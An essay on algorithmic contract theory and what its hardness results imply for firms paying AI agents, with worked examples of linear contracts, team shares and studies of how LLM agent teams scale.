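# What contract hardness results imply for delegating multi-part work to AI agents

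## Paying for work that cannot be watched

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how to pay for work when the payer sees the result but not the effort behind it. The payer, called the principal, sets the payments and receives the value of the work, while the agent does the work and bears its cost. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics for their contributions to the theory. Computer scientists later asked whether anyone can compute the best contract for a job with many parts. They have proved that often no fast method exists, in many cases assuming a widely believed conjecture, and that for some jobs even a rough approximation is too hard to compute. Firms now hand whole pieces of work to AI agents, so these theorems may matter outside computer science.

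*Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) introduces the subject with a website owner who hires a designer through a freelancing platform. If the owner pays a fixed fee, the designer earns the same for careful or careless work, and the owner cannot tell how much effort went in. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The usual answer is to pay for something the owner can measure and cares about, such as extra visitors or sales.

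### A firm and its coding agent

An AI service can take the designer's place. For example, a firm might hire another company's coding agent to repair a payment page that fails for some customers. The firm describes the fault and gets back a changed program. It can tell whether the page now works, but not which language model the service ran, how long the model reasoned, or whether the service reproduced the fault before changing the code. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) describes commercial coding agents in similar terms, with the client supplying an objective and receiving an output while the agent privately picks a model and a token budget. The token budget limits how much text the model may generate, and therefore how much computing someone has to pay for.

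Choices of this kind are hidden actions. Each one raises the chance of a working page, which benefits the firm, but costs the service money. Ordinary AI pricing does little about this. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) points out that payment per token can encourage wordiness, while a flat subscription can encourage a provider to lower quality to save money. It favours payment by outcome and notes that Amazon's guidance for business customers already recommends this. In Amazon's recruitment example, the client pays one sum for each candidate successfully screened and another for each successful hire.

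In these theorems, a contract is the principal's promise, made before the work begins, to pay amounts that depend on observed results. The service accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it takes its hidden actions, the job succeeds or fails, and the firm, as principal, pays what it promised.

The contract is subject to limited liability, which means that payments are never negative. The firm can withhold money after a failure, but it cannot fine the service. Without this restriction, the firm could in effect sell the job by charging the service an upfront fee and letting it keep the entire value of a working page. The service would then bear the full consequences of its choices and have every reason to make them well. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) defend the restriction partly because it excludes such trivial and unrealistic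 solutions.

When the only possible results are success and failure, the best contract pays nothing for failure and a fixed share of the value for success. That is a linear contract, and the Greek letter α (alpha) stands for the share. Set the value of success at 1 and the value of failure at 0. Let S be the set of actions that the service takes, f(S) the probability that the job then succeeds, and c(S) the total cost of those actions. The agent chooses S to maximise its expected payment minus its cost:

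α f(S) − c(S)

The principal keeps the rest of the expected value:

(1 − α) f(S)

The S in the principal's formula is the set of actions the agent chooses as its best response to α. The principal therefore controls only α and has to work out which set the agent will choose. *Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021) introduced this version of the problem, in which one agent may take any combination of actions from a list. In the basic model, the principal knows f and all the costs, and both sides care only about their average payoffs. If two sets are equally good for the agent, it takes the one more likely to succeed. This is mostly a convenience, because a slightly higher share would make the agent prefer that set anyway.

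### Three actions and one share

*Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) works through an example with three actions. In the software job, action 1 could be reproducing the fault, action 2 running the full set of tests, and action 3 a long session with the most expensive model. The actions add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively to the probability of success, regardless of which other actions the agent takes, and they cost 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4.

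Suppose the firm offers half the value. Reproducing the fault then brings the service 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 in expected payment and costs 0.10, a gain of 0.05. Running the tests brings in 0.10 and costs 0.10, so the service is indifferent and, by the convention, runs them. The expensive session brings in 0.25 but costs 0.40, so the service skips it.

Because these contributions add up, each action has its own threshold. The agent takes an action once α times the action's contribution covers its cost. The threshold is α = 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 for action 1, 0.1/0.2 = 1/2 for action 2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for action 3.

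| Share paid (α) | Actions taken | Probability of success | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The firm does best by paying a share of one half. It has no reason to pay a share between the thresholds. At 0.4, for example, the service still takes only action 1, and the firm keeps 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 instead of 0.20. Shares at which the agent's best response changes are called critical values, and the best linear contract always lies at one of them. Sreenivas and Larson's model includes an AI version of this, in which the service can run either of two language models. If the cheaper model becomes worth running first, the service may use it at low shares and switch to the stronger one only when the share passes a critical value.

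With all three actions the job would be certain to succeed, at a total cost of 0.6, so a firm that could watch the work and reimburse its cost would keep 0.40. The firm that cannot watch keeps 0.25, and its job fails half the time. It could get the agent to run the expensive session by raising the share to 0.8, but it would then pay that higher share on every success, including those it would have had without the session. Its expected payment would rise by 0.55, from 0.25 to 0.80, for an action that adds only 0.50 in value. The drop from 0.40 to 0.25 is the usual effect of moral hazard, and it arises even though the best contract here can be found with simple arithmetic.

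Finding the contract is easy in this example because n additive actions produce at most n critical values. It is also easy in the even simpler case where the agent picks a single action from a list. As *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* (2023) recounts, the principal uses linear programming, a fast, standard technique, to find the cheapest way to induce each action, and then picks the best. The problem gets harder when an agent can combine actions and the value of one depends on which others it takes. Three actions form 8 possible sets, and thirty form more than a billion. A principal with a team also has to decide whom to hire and how to divide the share among the members.

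### What "hard" means

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution, whether or not one can be found quickly.

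In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes someone at Meta who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is simple, but no known method finds one significantly faster than trying all the groups. Tens of thousands of other problems, including route planning and map colouring, are equivalent to this one, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for all. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as these. To prove that the contract problem is NP-hard, one shows that a fast algorithm for finding contracts could also solve some problem already known to be NP-hard.

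Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though Fortnow and most of his colleagues believe they do. If a theorem shows that a problem is "hard unless P = NP", concluding that the problem is hard requires assuming they are right. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains why it leaves the original question open.

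An NP-hard problem also does not necessarily need exponential time, which multiplies by a constant factor with each item added to the input. Many researchers used to assume that 3-SAT, a central NP-hard problem, required exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. The new algorithm still takes far longer than polynomial time, and it doesn't help in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input that would fit in any computer's memory.

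If the best contract is too hard to find, a principal might accept one that comes close. The approximation factor is the best achievable utility divided by the utility an algorithm guarantees, so 1 is perfect and larger numbers are worse. In the three-action example, a firm that pays 1/3 keeps 0.20 when it could have kept 0.25, which is a factor of 1.25.

For some problems, an algorithm can achieve an approximation factor as close to 1 as desired. If it runs in polynomial time for each fixed error ε, it is a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS). Its running time may still grow steeply as ε shrinks. For example, if a PTAS takes n^(1/ε) steps on an input of size n, halving ε squares its running time. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) must also run in time polynomial in 1/ε. If it takes n²/ε steps, halving ε only doubles its running time. For other problems, no fast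 algorithm can guarantee any constant factor, however large.

A separate difficulty is getting information about f. A full table of f for thirty actions has more than a billion entries, and no firm will ever have one. Theorists therefore assume that the algorithm gets information about f through two standard kinds of query. A value query returns the probability of success for a given set of actions. The firm might approximate this by commissioning trial runs in which the service follows a prescribed set of steps. A demand query takes a price for each action and returns the set that maximises f minus the total price.

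Dividing the agent's formula by α gives f(S) minus the sum of the prices c/α, one for each action in S. The answer to a demand query at those prices is therefore the set of actions the agent would choose for a share of α. In the example with α = 1/2, the prices are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and the answer is again actions 1 and 2. Demand queries are more powerful than value queries because a modest number of them can replace a value query, while the reverse is not true for many natural forms of f under standard assumptions.

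Some theorems state that finding the best contract takes exponentially many queries, which is a different claim from "hard unless P = NP". Suppose one set among a billion has a slightly higher chance of success than its neighbours, and nothing about the other sets reveals which one it is. A principal who can only ask about one set at a time has to keep asking until it finds that set, however cleverly it reasons between queries. Proofs of this type rely on no unproved conjecture and would hold even if P = NP. However, they apply only to a principal who must learn f by asking. A principal who has a short formula for f can study the formula instead, and then faces only computational hardness.

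### From the theorems to a constraint on principals

The theorems alone do not show that firms that hire AI are in difficulty. That conclusion requires an argument with five premises, set out here with the support a defender could offer for each.

1. *Hiring AI agents is paying for hidden actions on a joint result.* The firm with the broken payment page sees only whether the page works, and that result depends on many choices made out of sight. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) accordingly casts the user as principal and the model's provider as agent. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen treat an AI agent as maximising payment minus cost, and they say openly that this partly conflates the agent with the company behind it. As preliminary evidence they cite the coding tool Claude Code. Its creator, Boris Cherny, traced a decline on complex engineering tasks to two design changes,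 one that let the model decide how long to think and one that set its default effort to a middle level. Several agents may also share one job: Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe systems in which an orchestrating agent splits a task and passes the pieces to others.

2. *The best contract is intractable to find.* For a single agent, Dütting, Ezra and colleagues proved the problem NP-hard for a broad class of jobs in which each action adds less when the agent has already taken more of the others. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *The Query Complexity of Contracts*, then proved that for the same class even an algorithm with free access to demand queries needs exponentially many of them. With a team the problem is NP-hard even when the members' contributions simply add up.

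3. *Simple or approximate contracts are not good enough.* A principal who cannot compute the best share can still offer a round number. If that always cost it a few per cent, the hardness of the exact problem would interest theorists and hardly anyone else. The defender's best evidence is a theorem in Feldman's survey: for one agent and the class of jobs just described, no polynomial-time algorithm that relies on value queries can guarantee any constant factor, unless P = NP.

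4. *More computing power does not help.* Firms that hire AI agents can also use AI to design the contract, and computing gets cheaper every year. But each further action doubles the number of possible sets, so a machine a thousand times faster handles only about ten more actions by brute force. Where the obstacle is the number of queries, faster calculation between one query and the next changes nothing.

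5. *Actual jobs resemble the hard cases.* An NP-hardness theorem rules out a fast algorithm that works on every input. It allows fast algorithms that work on most inputs, or on all the inputs that anyone cares about, and Fortnow makes this point about P and NP in general. To reach a conclusion about real principals, the argument needs software repairs, marketing campaigns and the like to have the awkward structure that the proofs build on purpose.

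If all five hold, principals who hire AI agents are seriously constrained. Ordinary moral hazard already took the firm in the example from 0.40 to 0.25, which is what the best contract yields. The added constraint would be the gap between that 0.25 and what the firm gets from the contract it manages to find. The conclusion holds only if that gap is large, common in practice and impossible to close by spending more on the search.

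## How the parts of a job combine

Each theorem on hard contracts covers only a certain class of success functions f. The class describes how the amount one part of a job adds depends on which other parts get done. The parts can be the actions of a single agent, as in the three-action example, or the members of a team, in which case S is the set of agents who work. A part's marginal contribution to a set is how much f falls if only that part is removed.

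### Six classes of job

Feldman defines six classes. Five come from research on auctions, where they describe what a bundle of goods is worth to a bidder. The definitions assume that f is zero when nobody does anything and that adding another part never lowers it.

| Class | Condition on f | Example with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Each part adds a fixed amount, whatever else gets done | Each agent answers customers in one language, and the next customer's language is random |
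| Gross substitutes | Submodular, and a simple greedy search answers every demand query | Equally skilled agents attempt the same repair, and tests pick out one that works |
| Submodular | A part adds no more to a set than to any smaller set inside it | The same repair, attempted by agents of unequal skill |
| XOS | f is the highest of several additive functions | Agents contribute to one of two incompatible designs, and the firm uses the better result |
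| Subadditive | Two sets together achieve no more than the sum of what each achieves alone | One or two agents can finish only a basic app, while three can finish one that serves twice as many customers |
| Supermodular | A part adds no less to a set than to any smaller set inside it | Each agent builds one component, and the product needs all of them |

The first five form a chain in which each class contains the one before it and more besides:

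additive ⊂ gross substitutes ⊂ submodular ⊂ XOS ⊂ subadditive

Supermodular functions, which describe complements, stand outside the chain. Only additive functions belong to both.

The step from gross substitutes to submodular is the least obvious. Suppose agent A repairs a fault with probability 0.8 and agents B and C with probability 0.5 each. A repair is worth 1 to the client, who can buy their attempts for 0.48, 0.20 and 0.20. B and C together succeed with probability 0.75, which leaves the client 0.35 after paying. A alone leaves 0.32, and every other combination leaves less. If B's price rises to 0.24, the pair leaves only 0.31, so the client switches to A and drops C, even though C's price has not changed. This cannot happen with gross substitutes, where a higher price for one part never reduces demand for another. Greedy search, which adds the part with the largest net gain at each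 step, also fails here. At the original prices it starts with A, finds nothing worth adding and misses the better pair. Neither problem arises with three equally skilled agents.

XOS functions allow some increasing returns. Suppose A and B each contribute 0.3 to one design, C contributes 0.4 to a rival design, and only the better design counts. Then B adds nothing to C alone but adds 0.2 to A and C together. Subadditive functions allow stronger increasing returns. Suppose the basic app in the table serves 40% of customers and the full one 80%. Any additive function that totals 0.8 over three agents gives some pair at least 0.53, but no pair achieves more than 0.4. So f cannot be the maximum of several additive functions, which means it is not XOS.

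*Linear Contracts for Supermodular Functions Based on Graphs* (Pashkovich and Skitsko, 2024) studies a job whose value is a supermodular function, the number of pairs of working agents who can collaborate. Among four agents who can all collaborate with each other, two workers make one pair, three make three pairs and four make six, so each new worker adds more than the last.

Almost every result in the later sections depends on which class f belongs to. For example, a fast algorithm can get as close as desired to the best contract for a team when f is additive, but when f is supermodular, no fast algorithm can guarantee a contract within any constant factor of the best unless P = NP.

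### The share that makes a team member work

Suppose a firm pays several agents separately but sees only whether the whole job succeeds. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Contracts*, let each agent i either work at cost c_i or not work, and the firm promises it a share α_i of the value. If everyone in S works, agent i expects α_i f(S) − c_i. If it alone stops, it saves the cost and expects α_i f(S without i). It therefore works as long as

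α_i × [f(S) − f(S without i)] ≥ c_i

The bracket is the agent's marginal contribution, so the least share that makes it work is

α_i = c_i / [f(S) − f(S without i)]

The firm offers these shares to the members of S and nothing to anyone else. What it keeps, on average, is

g(S) = (1 − sum of the shares α_i) × f(S)

To find the best contract, the firm has to find the set S with the highest g(S). But g can rise and then drop below zero as agents are added, even when f is submodular and rises with every added agent. Dütting and colleagues give an example with two agents, each with a cost of 0.25. One agent succeeds with probability 0.5, and both together succeed with probability 0.75. To hire one, the firm pays a share of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and keeps an expected 0.25. When both work, each adds only 0.25 to the probability of success, so the firm has to promise each of them the entire value of the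 job. It would then owe twice what it receives, and g is −0.75.

### Redundant attempts

Suppose the firm with the broken payment page asks several agents to repair it and needs only one to succeed. Each attempt works with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and costs the agent 0.04 of the value of a working page. The probability that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − 0.5^k. The firm pays every agent if any attempt works. A later section covers contracts that pay only for the attempt that worked. Total surplus in the table is the expected value of the job minus the cost of the work, regardless of how the firm and the agents split it.

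| Agents working | Probability of success | Marginal contribution of each | Share for each | Firm keeps | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.32 | 0.035 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.64 | −1.46 | 0.7775 |

The firm hires two agents, although four would maximise total surplus. A third attempt would be worth making, since it adds 0.125 to the probability of success and costs only 0.04. But with three agents, each can rely on the other two, which economists call free riding, and its own work makes only half as much difference as it did with two. The firm would therefore have to double the share it pays each agent. The three shares would total 0.96, leaving almost nothing for the firm.

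### A pipeline

Suppose the repair has three stages. One agent changes the code, another converts the customer records, and a third moves everything to the live site. All three stages must succeed. Each stage succeeds with probability 0.9 if its agent makes an effort and 0.5 if it does not, and effort costs 0.05.

| Agents making an effort | Probability of success | Marginal contribution of each | Share for each | Firm keeps | Total surplus |
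|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | – | – | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1125 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.18 | 0.278 | 0.18 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.324 | 0.154 | 0.39 | 0.579 |

In this case, each agent needs a smaller share as others join, because careful work on one stage is worth more when the other stages are likely to be right. Paying all three agents is best, and paying only one is worse than paying none.

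In this pipeline the firm does best by paying either every agent or none, whatever effort costs. An agent's expected payment is its share times f, which equals c × 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 times its cost, however many others work. Each added agent therefore raises the total bill by the same amount (0.1125 here), while the gain in f grows from 0.1 for the first agent to 0.18 for the second and 0.324 for the third. If one agent is worth paying, the next is worth even more. Above a cost of about 0.09, the firm pays nobody. Full effort would still create more surplus than no effort up to a cost of about 0.20, so between those two costs the firm loses the whole team to moral hazard, whereas with redundant attempts it loses only part of the team.

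Feldman's definitions set f to zero when nobody works, but here f starts at 0.125 because stages done carelessly sometimes come out right. This doesn't affect the shares, which depend only on marginal contributions. After 0.125 is subtracted from every value, f is supermodular in the strict sense.

The figure of 0.39 assumes that the agents settle on the equilibrium the firm wants. If an agent expects the other two to make no effort, its effort adds only 0.1 to the probability of success. At a share of 0.154, that is worth about 0.015 to the agent, which is less than the cost of 0.05, so it is also an equilibrium for no agent to make an effort. The firm would then keep about 0.067, roughly half of what it gets by promising nothing. Two agents making redundant attempts don't have this problem, because an agent that expects the other to stay idle has more reason to work.

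### How AI teams perform as they grow

Since late 2025, several research groups have measured the effect of adding language-model agents to a job. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) comes closest to the case of redundant attempts. It tested 13 small open-weight models in teams of up to 30 copies on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right 54.4% of the time. On the harder MATH-500, the figures were 29.7% and 47.1%. If attempts succeeded independently, at least one of just two agents would be right on GSM8K 56.8% of the time. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the gain from each added agent shrinks much faster than in the worked example.

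When agents attempt the same problem independently, the job belongs to the gross substitutes class because each further attempt adds less than the one before. If a model solves a given problem with probability p, the nth attempt adds p(1 − p)^(n−1), and averaging over many problems preserves the pattern. But this assumes that something reliably recognises a correct answer. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had the agents vote instead, going from 2 agents to 30 gained only 0.3 points on GSM8K and at most 1.3 points on any of the five sets of questions. On GSM8K, each extra agent raised the chance of a correct answer by about 0.0001 on average. An agent whose cost was a thousandth of the job's value would need a share of about nine times that value to make its work worthwhile. The study's prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, which probably makes voting look worse than it usually is.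 The two models that reasoned first anyway gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from 30 voters.

Longer jobs give a similar curve when agents work separately. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on 12 tasks, such as writing fast code for graphics chips and formalising a mathematical proof. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer picked the best result. The first 20 separate agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Agents that shared a forum did better. On eight of the 12 tasks, a team of ten scored higher on average than the best of ten separate agents, so the team members were helping each other as well as providing extra attempts.

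This is still some way from complements. If f is supermodular and zero agents score zero, ten agents must score at least ten times as much as one. The largest ratio in Wang and colleagues' experiment was under seven. It came from the proof task, where a single agent averaged 3.5 points out of 100 and a team of ten averaged 23.2. This comparison assumes that the firm values every point equally. For a firm that needs most of the proof, which a single agent hardly ever delivers, the same ten agents could be strong complements. The class of f therefore depends on what the firm counts as success, as well as on how the agents work together.

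Teams can also become too large. Wang and colleagues ran single large teams on four of the tasks, and on all four the score dropped when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents, even though the larger team had more total computing time. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, the best mixed team of five models scored 83.2% by majority vote, while its strongest member alone scored 86.8%. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one. All six classes rule out such declines, but in the contract model a firm can easily avoid them by leaving out the extra agent. The firm could not make that agent work anyway, because a share of the joint success would reward it for staying idle.

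Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report the largest differences between parallel and sequential work in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents could examine regulatory news, company filings and operations in parallel, teams with a coordinator raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 80.8%. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. On fixing real software faults, teams scored 2% to 15% lower than a single agent. Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent's success rate passed about 45%, a finding reflected in the title of the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

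The experiment does not show that the financial tasks are substitutes or that the planning tasks are complements. Because the budget was fixed, each added agent took computing power away from the others, whereas in the contract model each agent brings its own effort. The Minecraft tasks were also not pipelines. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, and the teams created extra roles, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see. Finally, whether tasks are substitutes or complements depends on how the gain from each added agent changes as the team grows, and the experiment compared one agent with only one size of team.

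Kim and colleagues varied team size in a smaller test, using one, three, five, seven and nine agents. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro that worked without a coordinator did best with fewer. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) reports that larger teams, up to seven agents, usually did better on research tasks, though three agents sometimes beat five and five sometimes beat seven. In *MECoBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had teams of one to five agents do household chores in a simulator, sharing a fixed number of steps. As the teams grew, success rose at first and then fell.

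MECoBench also has a sequential version of its tasks that does resemble a pipeline. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, so they have to hand objects to one another. No agent can complete such a task alone, which makes them complements by design. Liu and colleagues ran this version with only two agents, so they did not measure the effect of a third or fourth stage.

Other studies of sequential work measure speed or token use. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of one to five agents coding jobs with 20 subtasks. When most subtasks had to wait for earlier ones, teams with assigned tasks used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents building web applications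 from 1 to 32 and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. These results are relevant to the cost c_i, which the theory treats as fixed for each agent but which in practice seems to depend on who else is on the team.

To calculate a share, a firm also needs to know what happens when an agent stays on the job but makes less effort, for example by running a cheaper model. The experiments instead compare agents that are present with agents that are absent. If an idle agent's stage in the pipeline always failed, as it would if the agent were missing, each agent's marginal contribution would be the full 0.729 and its share only 0.069. The firm would keep the entire surplus of 0.579 instead of 0.39. A firm that estimated f by removing agents would offer each agent a share of 0.069, and none of the three would make an effort.

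The marginal contributions of individual agents are also small compared with the noise in these experiments. Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems for each combination on their two software benchmarks, which left a margin of error of around 20 percentage points, more than the 12.5 points that the third redundant attempt adds in the worked example. Because most of the teams consisted of identical copies, the results also cannot distinguish gross substitutes from other submodular functions, since the two differ only when agents are unequal.

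There is even less evidence about jobs in which every part must succeed. Fortuna and Bertalanič list repairs to large software projects as an example but leave testing such jobs to future work. None of these studies measured a pipeline's success rate while making its stages careful one at a time, so the case for treating such jobs as supermodular still rests on the multiplication in the example above.

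## Hardness with one agent and many possible actions

A firm that hires a single agent chooses only the share α, and the best α is always a critical value. If the firm can list the critical values and find the agent's best response S at each, it can pick the α that maximizes what it keeps, (1 − α) f(S). This takes polynomial time if there are polynomially many critical values and a fast way to compute a best response. The class of f determines whether both conditions hold.

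### Listing the critical values

For a fixed set of actions S, the agent's payoff α f(S) − c(S) is a straight line in α. It starts at −c(S) when α is 0 and rises with slope f(S). The agent takes the set whose line is highest, so a critical value is a share at which one line overtakes another. The overtaking line must be steeper, which means that a higher share never leads to a lower probability of success. If the agent switches from S′ to S, the two lines meet at

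α = [c(S) − c(S′)] / [f(S) − f(S′)]

The agent adds an action when its share of the job's value reaches the extra cost divided by the extra probability of success. In the three-action example, it adds the expensive session at 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One line of Feldman's survey inverts this fraction, which would give 1.25, more than the whole value of the job, but the survey's algorithm uses the correct form.

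*Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* describes a recursive algorithm that finds every critical value between two shares L and R:

1. Compute the best responses at L and R. If they are the same set, there is no critical value between them.
2. If they differ, use the formula to find the share M at which the agent is indifferent between the two sets.
3. Compute the best response at M. If it is the set that the agent takes at R, then M is the only critical value.
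4. Otherwise, repeat the search from L to M and from M to R.

In the three-action example, the agent takes no actions at a share of 0 and all three at a share of 1, so M is 0.6/1.0 = 0.6. At 0.6, the agent takes actions 1 and 2, so the search splits. Between 0 and 0.6, M is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. At 0.4, the agent takes only action 1, so the search splits again and finds 1/3 and 1/2. Between 0.6 and 1, it finds 0.8.

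Finding the three critical values took seven best responses. Every split leaves at least one critical value on each side, so finding k critical values never takes more than 2k + 1 best responses. Mark Eisner and Dennis Severance published the method in 1976 for organising records in large databases. It works for any f but is useful only if k is small.

### Jobs with few critical values

With gross substitutes, greedy search computes the agent's best response quickly. The number of critical values can still exceed the number of actions, as another three-action example from Feldman shows. Suppose action 1 is a quick scan of the code, which costs 0.0125 and succeeds alone with probability 0.25. Action 2 is a thorough scan, which costs 0.0375 and succeeds alone with probability 0.5. Action 3 is a separate test, which costs 0.125 and succeeds alone with probability 0.25. The two scans catch mostly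 the same faults, so adding the quick scan to the thorough one raises the probability of success by only 0.05.

| Share paid (α) | Actions taken | Probability of success | Firm keeps | Sum of cost ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2375 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1 and 2 | 0.55 | 0.4125 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 6 |

As the share rises, the agent first takes the quick scan, then drops it for the thorough one, and later adds it back. The last column is the sum of the cost ranks of the actions taken, where 1 is the lowest cost and 3 the highest.

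Dütting and colleagues proved that with gross substitutes and no ties, the agent either adds one action or replaces one with a more expensive one at each critical value. Either change raises the sum of the chosen actions' cost ranks by at least 1. That sum cannot exceed 1 + 2 + … + n, so there are at most n(n + 1)/2 critical values, and the same limit holds when there are ties. For thirty actions the limit is 465, compared with more than a billion possible sets of actions. Feldman and Liat Yashin later extended the result to a larger class called ultra functions, for which a greedy search finds the best set of each size.

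Supermodular functions have even fewer critical values. They make actions complements, so each action becomes more worthwhile as the agent takes others, and a higher share makes all of them more attractive. The agent therefore never drops an action as the share rises. Each critical value adds at least one action, so n actions give at most n critical values. Finding the agent's best response also takes only polynomial time, because it amounts to minimising a submodular function.

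Suppose one service carries out all three stages of the pipeline in the previous section, at a cost of 0.05 for each careful stage. The only critical value is a share of 0.15/0.604, or about 0.25, where the service goes from making no effort to doing all three stages carefully. The firm keeps about 0.55, compared with 0.39 when it pays three separate agents.

### Jobs with too many critical values to list

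Outside these classes, the number of critical values can become very large. Dütting and colleagues showed this with a coverage function, a kind of submodular function in which each action covers some items on a list and f is the total weight of the items covered. A test suite is an example, with each test covering some parts of a program.

The construction builds the function one action at a time. With a single action there is one critical value. Suppose a job with k actions has 2^k − 1 critical values, one for every non-empty set. The construction then adds an action that is much more valuable and more expensive than the others. As the share rises from 0, the agent first works through every combination of the old actions, then drops them all and takes the new action alone. As the share rises further, the agent keeps the new action and goes through the same combinations of old actions in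 the same order. The new job therefore has 2(2^k − 1) + 1 = 2^(k+1) − 1 critical values. With thirty actions, every one of the billion or so sets is the agent's best response at some share.

This rules out checking every critical value, but a cleverer method might still find the best one. *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* leaves such a case open. In an AI version of its example, a service assigns models to subtasks, each model can take one subtask, and success depends on the best assignment. This f is XOS, and a standard matching algorithm computes the best response quickly, but the number of critical values can grow faster than any polynomial. If each model costs the same whichever subtask it takes, the problem reduces to gross substitutes and a fast algorithm exists.

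### When the firm cannot predict the agent

The first proof of NP-hardness uses a job with only two shares worth considering. The probability of success is the sum of the actions' contributions, capped at 1. Suppose three actions contribute 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and each costs the agent 1% of its contribution. At a share of 1%, the agent breaks even on any set whose contributions total at most 1, and by convention it chooses the most productive of these sets. Since 0.3 and 0.7 total 1, the job is certain to succeed and the firm keeps 0.99.

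If the third action contributes 0.6 instead, no set of actions totals exactly 1. At a share of 1%, the agent takes the actions worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the firm keeps 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. At 2%, the agent takes the actions worth 0.5 and 0.6, and the firm keeps 0.98. The best share is therefore 1% only if some of the contributions total exactly 1. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, so Dütting and colleagues conclude that finding the best contract is NP-hard too.

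However, the firm in this proof loses little if it can't find the best contract. Suppose the contributions are whole multiples of 1/Z, where Z is 10 in the example, and each action costs 1/Z² of its contribution, as in the proof. A firm that offers a share of 1/Z is then certain of success and keeps at least 1 − 1/Z. Subset sum is hard only when Z is enormous, because for smaller Z a computer can tabulate every reachable total. In the hard cases, then, a firm can earn almost as much as it would with the best contract without solving subset sum.

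The theorem behind the argument's third premise is stronger, because it rules out any constant factor for submodular f with value queries, unless P = NP. Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2023), in *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts*, proved it by starting from a coverage problem in which each action covers a fraction 1/k of a list, such as the possible causes of a fault. It is NP-hard to distinguish two cases:

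- Some k actions together cover the whole list.
- The actions overlap so much that any k of them cover at most about 63% of the list, and any 2k at most about 86%.

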